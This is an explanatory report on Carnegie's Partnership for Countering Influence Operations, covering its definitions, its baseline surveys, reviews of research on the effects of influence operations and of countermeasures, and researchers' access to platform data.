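# Carnegie's Partnership for Countering Influence Operations and AI-enabled disinformation

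## What the Partnership was and how it defined the problem

The Partnership for Countering Influence Operations (PCIO) was a research programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. It began in January 2020. It studied organised attempts to sway audiences, such as covert state campaigns on social media, and the steps that governments, companies and civil society take against them. Alicia Wanless and James Pamment, then nonresident scholars at Carnegie, first directed it together, and Wanless later led it alone. Carnegie's Information Environment Project (IEP), which Wanless also directs, now builds on its work.

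### Origins and activities

The founders believed that citizens, governments and technology companies were all struggling against influence operations, and that none would make much progress alone. According to the Social Media Lab, a Canadian research group that joined as an academic partner, PCIO aimed to answer difficult policy questions, find ways to measure what hostile operations achieve, and develop methods for evaluating countermeasures. A countermeasure is any step meant to prevent an operation, limit its spread or reduce its harm, such as fact-checking or removing accounts. Early partners included Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft, Mozilla and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The founders also planned a "Problem Book" that would break policy problems into questions researchers could answer.

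Much of PCIO's work was bringing people together. It engaged more than 1,000 people, according to the Carnegie Endowment's project page, *Partnership for Countering Influence Operations*. With Princeton University's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project, it convened three working groups of more than 40 researchers, who produced six studies on measurement. *The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Pamment, March 2020) briefed the new European Commission, and the EU's diplomatic service then commissioned Pamment to write a three-part series on the future of EU disinformation policy. Foundations, the Canadian government and several of the platforms under study funded PCIO, though Carnegie allowed donors no influence over findings.

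Dated documents suggest that PCIO gave way to the IEP between July 2024 and February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's list of PCIO publications has 54 items, the latest from 31 January 2024. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's counter-disinformation project, still introduced Wanless as PCIO's director in its interview of 1 July 2024, *Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment* (2024). Wanless, Lai and Hicks (2025) published *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* under the IEP's name on 11 February 2025. They credited the IEP with a year of preparatory work, so the new project was probably under way before the PCIO name fell out of use.

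### What counts as an influence operation

Thomas, Thompson and Wanless (2020), in *The Challenges of Countering Influence Operations*, defined influence operations as "organized attempts to achieve a specific effect among a target audience". An operation can meet this definition whether or not it is truthful, secret or foreign, and whatever its motive. The definition therefore covers both a drive to get people to vote and a foreign state's covert interference in the same election. They called influence operations "neither inherently good nor bad".

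Disinformation is a narrower term for false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation may use disinformation or rely entirely on true statements, and one person acting alone can spread disinformation without running an operation. Propaganda usually means persuasion for a state or political cause, which leaves out purely commercial campaigns. PCIO's definition is broader and includes advertising and ordinary electioneering. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) gives a fast-food billboard, a campaign video and a government polio vaccination drive as examples of everyday attempts at influence.

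A case that Thomas and colleagues investigated shows one reason for such a broad definition. Thirteen websites, probably run by a single operator or group in Israel, published inflammatory articles about Muslims and promoted them through at least nineteen social media pages to readers in Australia, Canada, Britain, the United States and elsewhere. One article used a video of a man terrorising an infant with gunshots and, quoting a tweet, presented it as Palestinian culture. The incident had happened in Saudi Arabia, where the authorities arrested the man. The article drew more than 39,900 engagements on Facebook. Most of the sites' content was slanted or out of context rather than plainly false, and the operators probably earned advertising revenue from it, so their motive could have been political, commercial or both. A definition that required a political purpose or proven lying might have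 excluded these sites.

The term covers both vaccination drives and covert war propaganda, so a government cannot use it to decide what to oppose. Thomas and colleagues left that choice to societies. PCIO returned to the question three years later.

### Three criteria for a malign operation

In August 2023 Yadav and colleagues proposed three tests of whether an influence operation is acceptable in a democracy:

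- Transparency: how clearly the audience can see where the operation comes from. Hiding a source of funding counts against it.
- Quality of content: how accurate, complete, timely and coherent the information is.
- Calls to action: what the operation urges people to do. Peaceable requests are more acceptable, and calls for violence or hatred less so.

An operation must pass all three tests to be acceptable. A campaign that spreads true information from a concealed source fails, and so does an open and peaceful campaign that spreads falsehoods. None of the tests depends on motive, which was hard to establish in the case of the thirteen websites, but the first still requires someone to find out who is behind the campaign.

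Yadav and colleagues applied the tests to the 2019 election campaign of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Party workers and volunteers from an allied Hindu nationalist organisation used electricity bills and voter rolls to sort voters by income, religion and caste, then built thousands of WhatsApp groups with messages tailored to these categories. The party used an estimated 900,000 people to create small local groups and forward material, which got round WhatsApp's limits of 256 members per group and five users per forwarded message. On Twitter, volunteers and automated accounts simulated popular support, which fails the transparency test. Researchers at Oxford classed more than a quarter of what the party shared on Facebook and WhatsApp before the vote as "junk news", which fails the quality test. The main call to action was to vote for the BJP.

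The tests thus separate malign conduct from campaigning itself, since data collection and targeting of this kind were legal in India and every party tries to win votes. However, Yadav and colleagues did not assess the rival Congress party's campaign. In April 2019 Facebook removed 687 pages linked to Congress and fifteen pro-BJP pages, and the pro-BJP pages had far more followers in total.

A covert campaign by a democracy is harder to judge. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print favourable stories written by American troops. The US government also hired the public relations firm Bell Pottinger for a $540 million covert programme that included television segments made to look as if Arabic-language news networks had produced them. Even an accurate newspaper story that only urged readers to stay calm would fail, because the readers did not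 know who wrote it. A defender could answer that an openly American story would have put the newspaper's staff in danger, or that deceiving an enemy army can shorten a war. Yadav and colleagues would extend their guidance to the military and the intelligence services. But their flat prohibition is on misleading "citizens", so it does not settle whether the wider campaign could mislead the Iraqi military decision-makers it also targeted.

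The other two tests are somewhat imprecise when applied to the same case. President Bush and three senior officials claimed on at least 532 occasions that Iraq had or sought weapons of mass destruction or had ties to al-Qaeda. Yadav and colleagues decline in their main text to call this disinformation because it remains unclear whether the officials knew the claims were untrue, but their summary table describes much of the material as knowingly false. The quality test doesn't depend on what the officials knew, since it concerns the content of the claims. Yadav and colleagues record the call to action as support for the US government and military, but they do not say whether urging a public to back an invasion is a call to violence.

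Applying the criteria would raise other disputes. Each criterion is a spectrum, and an operation must be acceptable on all three, but the paper sets no threshold for what is acceptable. Few election advertisements are complete, so a strict reading of "quality" would condemn most of them. Yadav and colleagues left out the scale of an operation because they considered it less relevant to democratic principles, yet several of their guiding questions concern scale, and they call the scale of the Iraq campaign devastating. All three of their cases (the third is climate change denial in the United States) failed. They did not apply the full set of questions to the polio drive or any other benign campaign, so the paper has no worked example of an operation that passes.

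### The baseline studies

Before it tried to decide what was acceptable, PCIO set out to describe who was working on the problem and what they knew. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it published a series of surveys, reviews and data sets that it called baselines.

For *Survey on Countering Influence Operations Highlights Steep Challenges, Great Opportunities*, Smith and Thompson (2020) surveyed 53 people who said they worked in the field, then asked seventeen of its leading figures fourteen open-ended questions. When the larger group ranked six challenges, 59 percent placed lack of access to corporate or government data first or second. Almost 40 percent ranked lack of funding that high, and a third each did so for missing definitions and missing research standards. Respondents used 31 different terms for influence operations or their techniques. The sample was small and self-selected,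 and PCIO had chosen the six challenges in advance, so the percentages are better evidence of this community's complaints than of what held it back.

PCIO's *Mapping Worldwide Initiatives to Counter Influence Operations* (Smith 2020) catalogued 460 initiatives, found through open-source research and recommendations from contacts. Of these, 44 percent were in North America and 37 percent in Europe, a concentration Smith attributed partly to the team's own languages and networks. Fact-checking and support for journalism accounted for 38 percent of the initiatives and long-term academic research for another 38 percent, while 6 percent investigated specific campaigns and 3 percent actively disrupted them. Governments ran only 5 percent of the initiatives.

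Experts nonetheless looked mainly to governments for action. Yadav (2020), in *Countering Influence Operations*, reviewed 84 papers with policy recommendations from 51 organisations in North America and Western Europe. Of these, 89 percent addressed governments and only 23 percent gave detailed steps for carrying out their proposals. More than half called for greater collaboration, but 74 percent were not cited by any other paper in the set, perhaps partly because 35 of the papers appeared in 2019 and had little time to attract citations. Yadav also found no clear trend towards more detailed proposals, which is consistent with experts not building on one another's work.

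Two further reviews covered the platforms. *Platform Interventions* (Yadav 2021) examined changes to product design, such as labels on disputed posts or links that redirect users to a health authority. Yadav searched company announcements and news reports and found 92 such changes on fourteen platforms since 2015. The company stated whether or how it had tested the change for effectiveness before full release in only 8 percent of cases. Yadav counted only initial announcements and thought companies had probably run tests they did not disclose.

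For the Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021), PCIO collected the public rules of thirteen platforms and coded 154 policies by whether they dealt with actors, behaviour, content, distribution or effects. Behaviour, such as spamming or harassment, was the most common subject, closely followed by content. The policies rarely used words like "disinformation". Platforms had mostly divided the problem into specific offences, which makes rules easier to apply but allows a careful operator to come close to breaking several rules without clearly breaking any. Few policies dealt with effects, and PCIO's explanation was that platforms can observe behaviour and content far more easily than a post's effect on people's beliefs.

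The complaint about standards led PCIO to found the Influence Operations Researchers' Guild in October 2020. Investigators had no agreed way to expose a campaign without violating the privacy of bystanders, or to state how confident they were in naming a culprit. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that other investigative professions handle such questions through training and certification, which this one lacked. The Guild was meant to bring investigators together to work out shared principles. Alliance for Europe now hosts the Guild.

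From this work PCIO drew three obstacles, which it lists in the project description that accompanies Smith and Thompson's survey and the other studies:

- Platforms do not report enough for outsiders to know what data exist.
- No rules govern how platforms may share data with researchers, or for what purposes.
- No international mechanism supports research collaboration on a large scale.

The survey supports the first two most directly, and the uncited policy papers give some support to the third. All three concern the conditions for research, and the baseline studies do not test whether removing them would lead to better countermeasures.

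### From operations to the information environment

Wanless had doubts about the field's focus from early on. In *On Disinformation*, Wanless (2020) observed that even when evidence exposes a campaign, its effects are hard to measure and harder still to counteract. By 2024, in an interview with EUvsDisinfo, Wanless was describing disinformation as one problem among many. Wanless's alternative drew on ecology. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Alicia Wanless*, Wanless's doctorate at King's College London combined strategic theory with ecology to explain conflict over information. On Lawfare's podcast *Information Ecology with Alicia Wanless*, Wanless made a comparison with environmental policy, in which false content resembles pollution in a complex system and a measure against it can have side effects elsewhere.

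The IEP studied this wider system. By "information environment", the Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project* page means the whole setting in which people take in information and try to understand the world, with tools as old as the alphabet and as new as AI. Social media is only part of it. Wanless and colleagues use "information ecosystem" to mean a community within that environment whose members can understand one another and share the means to communicate, such as a country, a university campus or the speakers of Lakota.

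The change had two practical reasons. First, democracies were tightening control over information with little evidence about the results, and *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025) argues that such efforts often do more harm than good. Second, researchers could not tell what a new technology or law had changed, because nobody had recorded conditions beforehand. Wanless and colleagues wanted records for information like the long records climate scientists have of temperature and water levels. Samantha Bradshaw, a researcher outside Carnegie, also supported a wider view. In Tech Policy Press' *The Past, Present and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, she objected that talk of an "information war" invites people to see the problem only in military terms.

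To choose what to measure, the IEP reviewed 133 existing indices and consulted 33 researchers from twenty countries, who helped generate 124 candidate factors. The framework of February 2025 keeps those that researchers can measure repeatedly, in numbers and across cultures. It has sixteen subcategories under three headings:

- People: demographics, and capacity, meaning skills such as literacy and numeracy.
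- Technologies: the devices people own, the services available to them, their use of those services, infrastructure and outages.
- Outputs: advertising, content moderation, requests to platforms for intervention, state surveillance, the availability, closure and consumption of news media, website use, and trends in news topics.

The framework is meant for comparing countries and tracking changes over time. Wanless and colleagues ask, for example, whether disinformation sparks riots more easily where literacy is falling, many newcomers have arrived, newspapers dwell on migration and public services are in decline. Researchers cannot answer that by studying a single campaign. Using the framework also largely avoids the need to judge what posts and articles say, partly because such judgements had drawn disinformation research into politics.

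That choice makes the framework less precise. Wanless and colleagues suggest that a jump in advertising spending can indicate an influence operation, but note that spending often rises before elections, when lawful campaigns also buy advertisements. They concede that how often a news topic appears means little without context. They do not weight the factors, and they leave the question of how the factors affect one another for later. Other researchers have used ecology more strictly. *Resilience and elasticity of co-evolving information ecosystems* (2020) presents a formal model in which competition for attention and mutual benefit between users and pieces of content drive the system's behaviour. The IEP's framework has no such mechanism and is closer to a national statistical inventory.

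Long-term data are also scarce. Population and infrastructure figures are often available, but few countries have taken part more than twice in the OECD's tests of adult skills. The IEP planned to recruit national teams to find out what records exist and how to fill the gaps. Its current aim, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* page, is to identify the conditions that make a country's ecosystem resilient to shocks such as foreign interference or a new technology. The advisers include Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell, and David Scales, a physician at Weill Cornell Medicine who studies health information. Wanless and colleagues expect to learn what a healthy ecosystem would look like in a democracy only after many countries have built such records.

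## Measuring what influence operations and countermeasures do

Researchers can look for the results of an influence operation at four levels. Reach is the number of people who could have seen the material. Engagement is what they did with it online, such as clicking, commenting or sharing. The third level is a change in belief, and the fourth is a change in behaviour, such as voting differently or refusing a vaccine. A result at one level does not imply a result at the next. Many people engaged on Facebook with the article that misrepresented Palestinian culture, but some may have been objecting to it, and others may have already agreed with it.

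Platforms and academics tend to measure different things. *Evidence-Based Misinformation Interventions* (Green, Gully and colleagues, 2022), which PCIO published with Princeton, reports that platform researchers favour outcomes they can track across millions of users, such as shares, clicks and time spent on a page. Academics usually cannot alter a platform or track who saw what, so they often run small laboratory studies of "discernment", the ability to tell true content from false. Neither group often measures what people do offline. For example, a change that reduces the sharing of anti-vaccine posts might leave vaccination rates unchanged.

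Even with a good measure of belief, researchers cannot establish an effect without a comparison. People choose what they read, and propagandists choose whom to target, so those who see an operation's material differ from those who don't. If a candidate's supporters see the most propaganda in the candidate's favour, researchers cannot tell from their votes whether it worked. They need to compare exposed people with unexposed people who would otherwise have thought and acted alike. Researchers can create such groups by assigning people at random. Where that is impossible, they look for natural experiments, such as a hill that blocks a television signal from one of two similar villages.

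### What the review of 82 studies found

PCIO commissioned Princeton's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project to review research on the effects of influence operations. The reviewers accepted a study if it examined a specific population that an operation had targeted, compared the beliefs or behaviour of exposed and unexposed people, and met minimum statistical standards. They found 82 such studies published between 1995 and 2020. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, June 2021) summarised the results for policymakers.

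The strongest findings concerned exposure through traditional mass media over four to thirty years and exposure through social media over days. People in Ukraine who had repeatedly watched Russian-backed television appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. In Taiwan, pro-Beijing media had a similar effect overall but the opposite effect on people who already viewed China negatively. German soldiers who had heard strong Nazi propaganda for years took greater risks in combat. Short-term changes in the social media activity of Germany's far-right AfD party had a modest but detectable effect on racially motivated violence.

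Of the 82 studies, 74 percent examined mass media and only 21 examined social media, 14 of which covered only Facebook or Twitter. No study measured effects over weeks or months, the period in which many defences operate. For instance, platforms changed their rules in the months around the 2020 American election, and US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted a Russian operation around the 2018 midterms. The reviewers also found no direct comparison of tactics, so a government could not learn from the literature whether automated accounts deserved more attention than, say, paid commentators.

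The review's 82 studies support the claim that media can change beliefs and behaviour much better than they support the claim that covert operations usually do, because the review covered much more than covert operations. Its evidence that long-running operations can win votes includes "The Fox News Effect", a 2007 paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan on media bias and voting in the United States. Fox News might fit PCIO's broad definition of an influence operation, but it broadcasts openly under its own name and has little in common with a covert foreign campaign. The social media evidence includes research on how social networks affected protest and xenophobia in Russia. This research concerns the networks themselves at least as much as any organised campaign on them.

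The effects were also often small. In a later recoding of the same 82 studies, 34 found a small effect, ten found none or nearly none, and only four found a large one. Effects were weaker in real settings, where about 61 percent of studies found a small effect or less, compared with a third of those in contrived settings. These ratings involved judgement, since a rise in a party's vote share and a shift on an attitude scale have no common unit. Publication bias may also make the effects look larger than they are, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. But a small effect can matter if an operation reaches a whole country or an election is close.

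### Russian accounts and American voters

Bateman and colleagues counted just one study of a foreign government using social media to sway voters in a democratic election. They correctly reported that it found no effect on Twitter users' beliefs, but wrongly said it covered the 2016 American presidential election. The study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), examined Twitter users in late 2017. By then Twitter had already removed many accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. The people who interacted with the remaining accounts were mostly strong partisans, who are the least likely to change their minds. Bail said in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* (2019) that the results "cannot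 speak to the influence of trolls in the 2016 election". The review therefore contained no study of that election, the case that had most alarmed policymakers.

Two years after the review, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They used a panel of about 1,500 American Twitter users who had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and again after the vote. They collected the tweets of every account these people followed and identified the ones that came from the IRA. Twitter did not release data on which tweets each person viewed, so the study measured potential exposure, meaning the tweets that could have appeared in someone's feed.

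Potential exposure averaged about four IRA tweets a day but was very unevenly distributed. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. The average user could also have seen roughly four times as many tweets from politicians as from the IRA, and twenty times as many from news media. Eady and colleagues found no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

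This is good evidence against a broad effect of the Twitter campaign on voters, but weaker evidence about the people most exposed to it. One percent of the sample is about fifteen people, too few to reveal anything but a very large change. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and some users probably never saw the tweets that the study attributed to their feeds, which could hide a real effect. Joshua Tucker, a coauthor of the study, argued in the interview *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) that exposure was so concentrated that the measure probably still separated people who saw many of the tweets from those who saw none. Tucker also stressed that the results do not cover the IRA's work on Facebook or Russia's hacking and leaking of data. In NYU CSMaP's *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race highly concentrated*, Eady warned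 against concluding that those other activities had no impact on the election or on faith in its integrity.

*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, 2026) analysed complete archives of seven state campaigns on Twitter, with about 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts, and compared five of the campaigns with matched ordinary users. Among the posts that spread furthest, the operations' own amplification supplied between 0.10 and 5.31 percent of the reach, and outside users supplied the rest. Moral and emotional language, which earlier work had credited with making posts spread, predicted engagement no better than a meaningless placebo variable. Operators mostly followed scripts and showed little sign of learning from what succeeded. The study did not measure whether readers changed their minds, but its findings on reach and engagement count against the idea that a state can manufacture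 popularity at will.

### What the review of countermeasures found

PCIO commissioned a second review from the same Princeton project, on countermeasures. *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures* (Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro, 2021) found 223 studies published since 1972. Each compared people who had encountered a countermeasure with people who had not, measured a clearly defined outcome, had some relevance to real-world behaviour and gave enough detail for a reader to judge its credibility.

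Fact-checking performed best, with corrections or labels reducing false beliefs in 133 of the studies. Corrections worked better when they offered an alternative explanation of events, and one experiment found videos more effective than a long article. Corrections rarely erased the original claim's influence completely, since people often kept using the claim to interpret later events. Some early experiments reported a "backfire effect", in which corrections strengthened the false belief, but later researchers found this hard to reproduce.

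The evidence that fact-checking changes conduct is much less encouraging. Corrections of politicians' false claims reduced belief in the claims but not support for the politicians. In one study, fact-checking videos helped people judge headlines, but they kept sharing false and untrustworthy news on Twitter. In another, researchers used human-looking automated accounts to correct Twitter users who had posted false political news. Those users then shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content.

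Few studies could have detected such a reversal. Courchesne and colleagues found that 87 percent of the studies were conducted in survey experiments, laboratories or simulated social media. About 42 percent measured beliefs, 27 percent intended behaviour and 23 percent factual knowledge. Only 6 percent observed offline behaviour and 2 percent online behaviour. Even the 6 percent may overstate what researchers know, because elsewhere in the article they identify only one study with evidence on how a countermeasure affected later real-world behaviour.

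The research also covered little of what platforms were doing. None of the 223 studies examined account removal, and almost none examined changes to recommendation algorithms. PCIO's summary of the review, *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021), added that no study had tested redirection, in which a platform invites users to visit an authoritative source, even though this was by far the most common product feature that platforms used against influence operations. Lack of platform data explains part of this mismatch. Convenience explains some of the rest, since experiments on fact-checking are easy to run and likely to be published.

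*Countermeasures to misinformation* (Gopalan, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 400 studies from 2010 to 2024 but found few on misinformation about education, even though such misinformation is widespread.

### The studies PCIO and Princeton supported

PCIO convened three working groups with Princeton to fill some of these gaps. Several of the resulting projects, described on Carnegie's page about the initiative, measured what was happening on platforms. One team found that YouTube had removed 34 percent of the American anti-vaccine content it tracked but only 9.8 percent of the Brazilian content. Others studied abuse of journalists in Brazil and found that women received more than twice as many offensive messages on Twitter as their male colleagues. This work extended research beyond the United States and Europe, but it described the problem without estimating its effects.

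Other projects tested countermeasures on real users. One used targeted advertisements on Twitter to remind people to think about accuracy, a method that let outsiders experiment on a live platform. Another studied the mass removal of accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Interest in Gab, a lightly moderated alternative network, rose and stayed higher. Discussion there increased and shifted towards hate speech, claims of voter fraud and complaints of censorship.

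The most detailed causal evidence came from *Removal of Anti-Vaccine Content Impacts Social Media Discourse* (Mitts, Pisharody and Shapiro, 2022), which followed 160 Facebook groups that discussed COVID-19 vaccines between April and September 2021. Facebook removed 36 anti-vaccine groups during that time. Because the researchers had begun tracking the groups beforehand, they could still identify Twitter users who had linked to the removed groups. They then tested whether these users posted more or less anti-vaccine material on Twitter.

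The method is called stacked difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Facebook removes one group in May and another in August. The table gives the average number of anti-vaccine keywords each set of Twitter users posts in the month before and the month after a removal.

| Twitter users | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the group removed in May | 10 | 13 | +3 |
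| Linked to groups still online in May | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Linked to the group removed in August | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Linked to groups still online in August | 5 | 6 | +1 |

In May, keyword use rises by three among users who lost a group, but it also rises by one among the comparison users, perhaps because vaccines are in the news. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of two. The same calculation for August gives one. "Stacking" means lining up these comparisons by the date of removal and estimating them together, which here gives a simple average of 1.5. It also keeps users who lost a group in May out of the comparison group for August, when they may still be reacting to that loss.

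The subtraction is valid only if both sets of users would have changed by the same amount had Facebook done nothing. That assumption could fail if Facebook removed groups because they were becoming more extreme, since those groups' followers might have been growing more vocal anyway.

Mitts and colleagues found that Twitter users who had linked to removed Facebook groups used 10 to 33 percent more anti-vaccine keywords in the following month than users who had linked to surviving groups. The final version of the paper, published at a computing conference in June 2022, gives the same range as PCIO's earlier summary, which more loosely described an increase in "anti-vaccine rhetoric". The researchers concluded that moderation needed to work across platforms, according to The Independent's *Banning anti-vax groups on Facebook only drives them to Twitter, study suggests*.

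This finding does not show that the removals did more harm than good. The users in the study cared enough about a group to link to it from another platform, so they were probably among its most committed followers. Casual members may have stopped seeing anti-vaccine material altogether. Counting keywords on Twitter cannot show the net change in what everyone saw, or whether anyone refused a vaccine as a result.

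Later research on engagement across whole platforms was also discouraging. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall, and the remaining content became more misinformative and more politically polarised. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* reported that the analysis covered more than 200,000 posts and that groups had boosted one another's content and reposted deleted material. On Twitter, *Explaining Twitter's inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a larger share of vaccine tweets after removals began.

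Studies have therefore begun to fill the gap in evidence on removal that existed at the time of the 2021 review, and the results for vaccine content are mostly poor. These results may not apply to covert state networks, because anti-vaccine groups had real members who wanted to keep talking, while a network of fake personas has no such community of its own to rebuild.

### Ten interventions compared

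*Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Bateman and Jackson 2024), a guide published in January 2024 that Carnegie lists under both PCIO and the IEP, brings together the evidence on ten interventions. For each one, it assesses how much researchers know about it, how effective it seems, and how easily it can work at scale.

| Intervention | Evidence in its favour | Main doubt or cost |
|---|---|---|
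| Supporting local journalism | The decline of local newspapers has eroded civic knowledge and trust | No direct test of whether reviving them helps; expensive |
| Media literacy education | Training can help people identify false stories and unreliable sources | Slow and costly to provide widely |
| Fact-checking | Corrects false beliefs about specific claims | Often leaves attitudes and behaviour unchanged |
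| Labelling social media content | Large, assertive labels reduce belief and sharing | Cautious labels often fail; unlabelled content may gain or lose trust undeservedly |
| Counter-messaging | Appeals to feelings and narrative work better than facts alone | Needs costly audience research; can resemble political advocacy |
| Election and campaign cybersecurity | Known practices would prevent some leaks and breaches | Voters may still distrust a secure system |
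| Statecraft, deterrence and disruption | Can interrupt foreign operations at sensitive times | Little evidence of lasting deterrence |
| Removing inauthentic networks | Continuous removal might reduce influence and impose costs | Fragmentary data; the networks may have little influence anyway |
| Reducing data collection and targeted advertising | Privacy rules make personalised persuasion less effective | Such persuasion is only modestly effective; small businesses and activists bear costs |
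| Changing recommendation algorithms | Algorithms intensify divisions that begin elsewhere | Threatens platforms' business model; would suppress some legitimate content |

No intervention was at once well studied, very effective and easy to scale. Fact-checking had the strongest research behind it, but its results depended on wording, presentation and source in ways researchers did not understand well. More recent advice has not changed that judgement. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, still recommended concise corrections and "inoculation", which prepares people for misleading messages before they meet them. It also concluded that the threat could not be eliminated, because false narratives exploit normal habits of mind.

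Ferrara found that accounts in state campaigns coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched real users, which should help platforms find inauthentic networks. But outside users supplied nearly all the reach of the most successful posts, so removing only the accounts an operation uses to amplify itself would probably achieve little. Platforms would have to remove the original sources before outside users shared their posts.

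Bateman and Jackson recommended that governments invest in a mixed portfolio of measures. It would combine those with fairly good evidence, such as fact-checking and labels, with slower, more expensive and riskier investments in local journalism and media literacy. Governments would plan how to reassess each policy so that they could shift money as they learned. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it avoids judging each measure by whether it solves the whole problem.

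The comparison with investing is imperfect, however, because an investor can see what each holding has earned, while a government that funds both fact-checking and local news may be unable to tell which of them helped. Bateman and Jackson acknowledge that the underlying problem is hard to measure and that policies can reinforce or undermine one another. They also chose their ten interventions partly because researchers could plausibly study them, and left out reforms to political parties, campaign finance and platform competition that they thought might do more good. A portfolio drawn only from their list would therefore be weighted towards measurable interventions, and rebalancing it would require better outcome data than exist for most of the ten.

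## Getting data from platforms and building shared research tools

Researchers can study a platform using data the company gives them, the company's reports about itself, or data they collect themselves. Company data can show who saw a post and what they did next, so it is the best source for studying effects. Company reports can show how many accounts a platform removed or how its rules changed, but outsiders usually cannot check the figures. Independent collection can show what circulates on several platforms at once. Researchers may download public posts, which do not show who read them, or ask volunteers to share their records, although volunteers may differ from other users.

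PCIO worked on all three. It began with access to company data, the lack of which its survey respondents ranked as their main obstacle.

### A research centre on the defence model

*Collaborative Models for Understanding Influence Operations* (Shapiro, Nedashkovskaya and Oledan, June 2020) examined why companies and academics had struggled to study these operations. A company that studies itself has the data but little credibility, because it has a financial reason to hide bad results. It also cannot see what an operation does on rival platforms, and its managers tend to prefer work that improves a product within months to research that takes years.

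Outside researchers had fared little better. In 2018 Facebook, several foundations and scholars from Harvard, Stanford and other universities set up Social Science One. An academic commission would identify useful data, Facebook would anonymise it, and researchers would publish their findings without needing the company's approval. Anonymising the data proved technically and legally much harder than the organisers had expected. Facebook released far less detail than it had promised, and some funders withdrew.

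Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues thought American defence and statistical institutions had already dealt with similar obstacles:

- Privacy and security: the US Census Bureau runs secure data centres at 29 locations. Researchers pass a background check and swear lifelong confidentiality, and they analyse the data only on computers that the centres control.
- Commercial secrecy: the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit organisation, sees the costs of competing arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The companies trust it partly because its contracts forbid it to profit from what it learns.
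- Publication rights: research centres such as those run by the RAND Corporation have contracts that limit the government's power to block their findings. The government still controls the release of the most sensitive studies.

*Research Collaboration on Influence Operations Between Industry and Academia* (Shapiro, Thompson and Wanless, December 2020) proposed a similar centre for influence operations. Platforms would provide most of the money, and governments, universities and foundations could add to it. The centre would have permanent staff, convert data from several companies into standard formats and hold it on one secure system. At first only its employees would use the data, but outside researchers might later apply for access. Companies would check drafts for confidential information and comment on the findings, and the centre would publish their comments with its replies. The centre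 would first trace how operations spread across platforms, then study their effects and finally test countermeasures, because each step would require more trust from the companies.

The proposal left open the important question of whether the defence model would work if platforms replaced the government as sponsor. A platform has a strong reason to avoid research that might drive away users or invite regulation. Governments also have interests that can affect how research is used, as RAND's work on the Vietnam War illustrates. One RAND study found that American attacks were demoralising the enemy, and officials allegedly used it to justify continuing them. At least one other study in the same series found the opposite. In June, Shapiro and colleagues took the publication of conflicting results as a sign of independence. But the episode suggests that a sponsor can leave researchers free to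 publish and still act only on the findings it likes.

### Platform money and independence

PCIO had a similar conflict of interest, because it took money from platforms while recommending a research centre that would depend on them. Facebook, its subsidiary WhatsApp, and Twitter were among PCIO's funders when it published both papers. Microsoft gave money for the June paper, and Shapiro had served on paid advisory groups for Facebook and Twitter. The Carnegie Endowment lists Google and Meta among the IEP's donors.

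Carnegie reviews all donations and does not let donors approve drafts, choose who takes part in a project, or influence findings and recommendations. PCIO also disclosed its funders and Shapiro's advisory work in its papers. These safeguards mainly protect a study's conclusions. They do less to stop researchers from avoiding a subject because they fear that a donor will not renew a grant. Unlike PCIO, the proposed centre would have given companies a formal part in choosing its research topics. Pooling the companies' money would have stopped any one of them from paying for a particular study, but would not have helped if they all disliked the same question.

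PCIO's record is somewhat reassuring. It published Yadav's finding that platforms rarely disclosed whether they had tested their countermeasures, and it later asked its donors' industry to disclose far more.

### From voluntary access to a legal duty

In December 2020 Shapiro and colleagues cited three signs of progress: Twitter's public archive of state-backed operations, a joint study of that year's American election by Facebook and university researchers, and Facebook's decision to give academics access to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking how public posts spread. All three depended on the companies' willingness to continue them.

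Much of this access has since disappeared. Quintana Mathé's *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* lists the closure of CrowdTangle, Twitter's academic interface for downloading posts, and Meta's data on shared links. Twitter also ended affordable access to a 10 percent sample of its posts. Tech Policy Press' *Seeing the Digital Sphere* adds that Reddit removed data tools and that some researchers faced threats of lawsuits.

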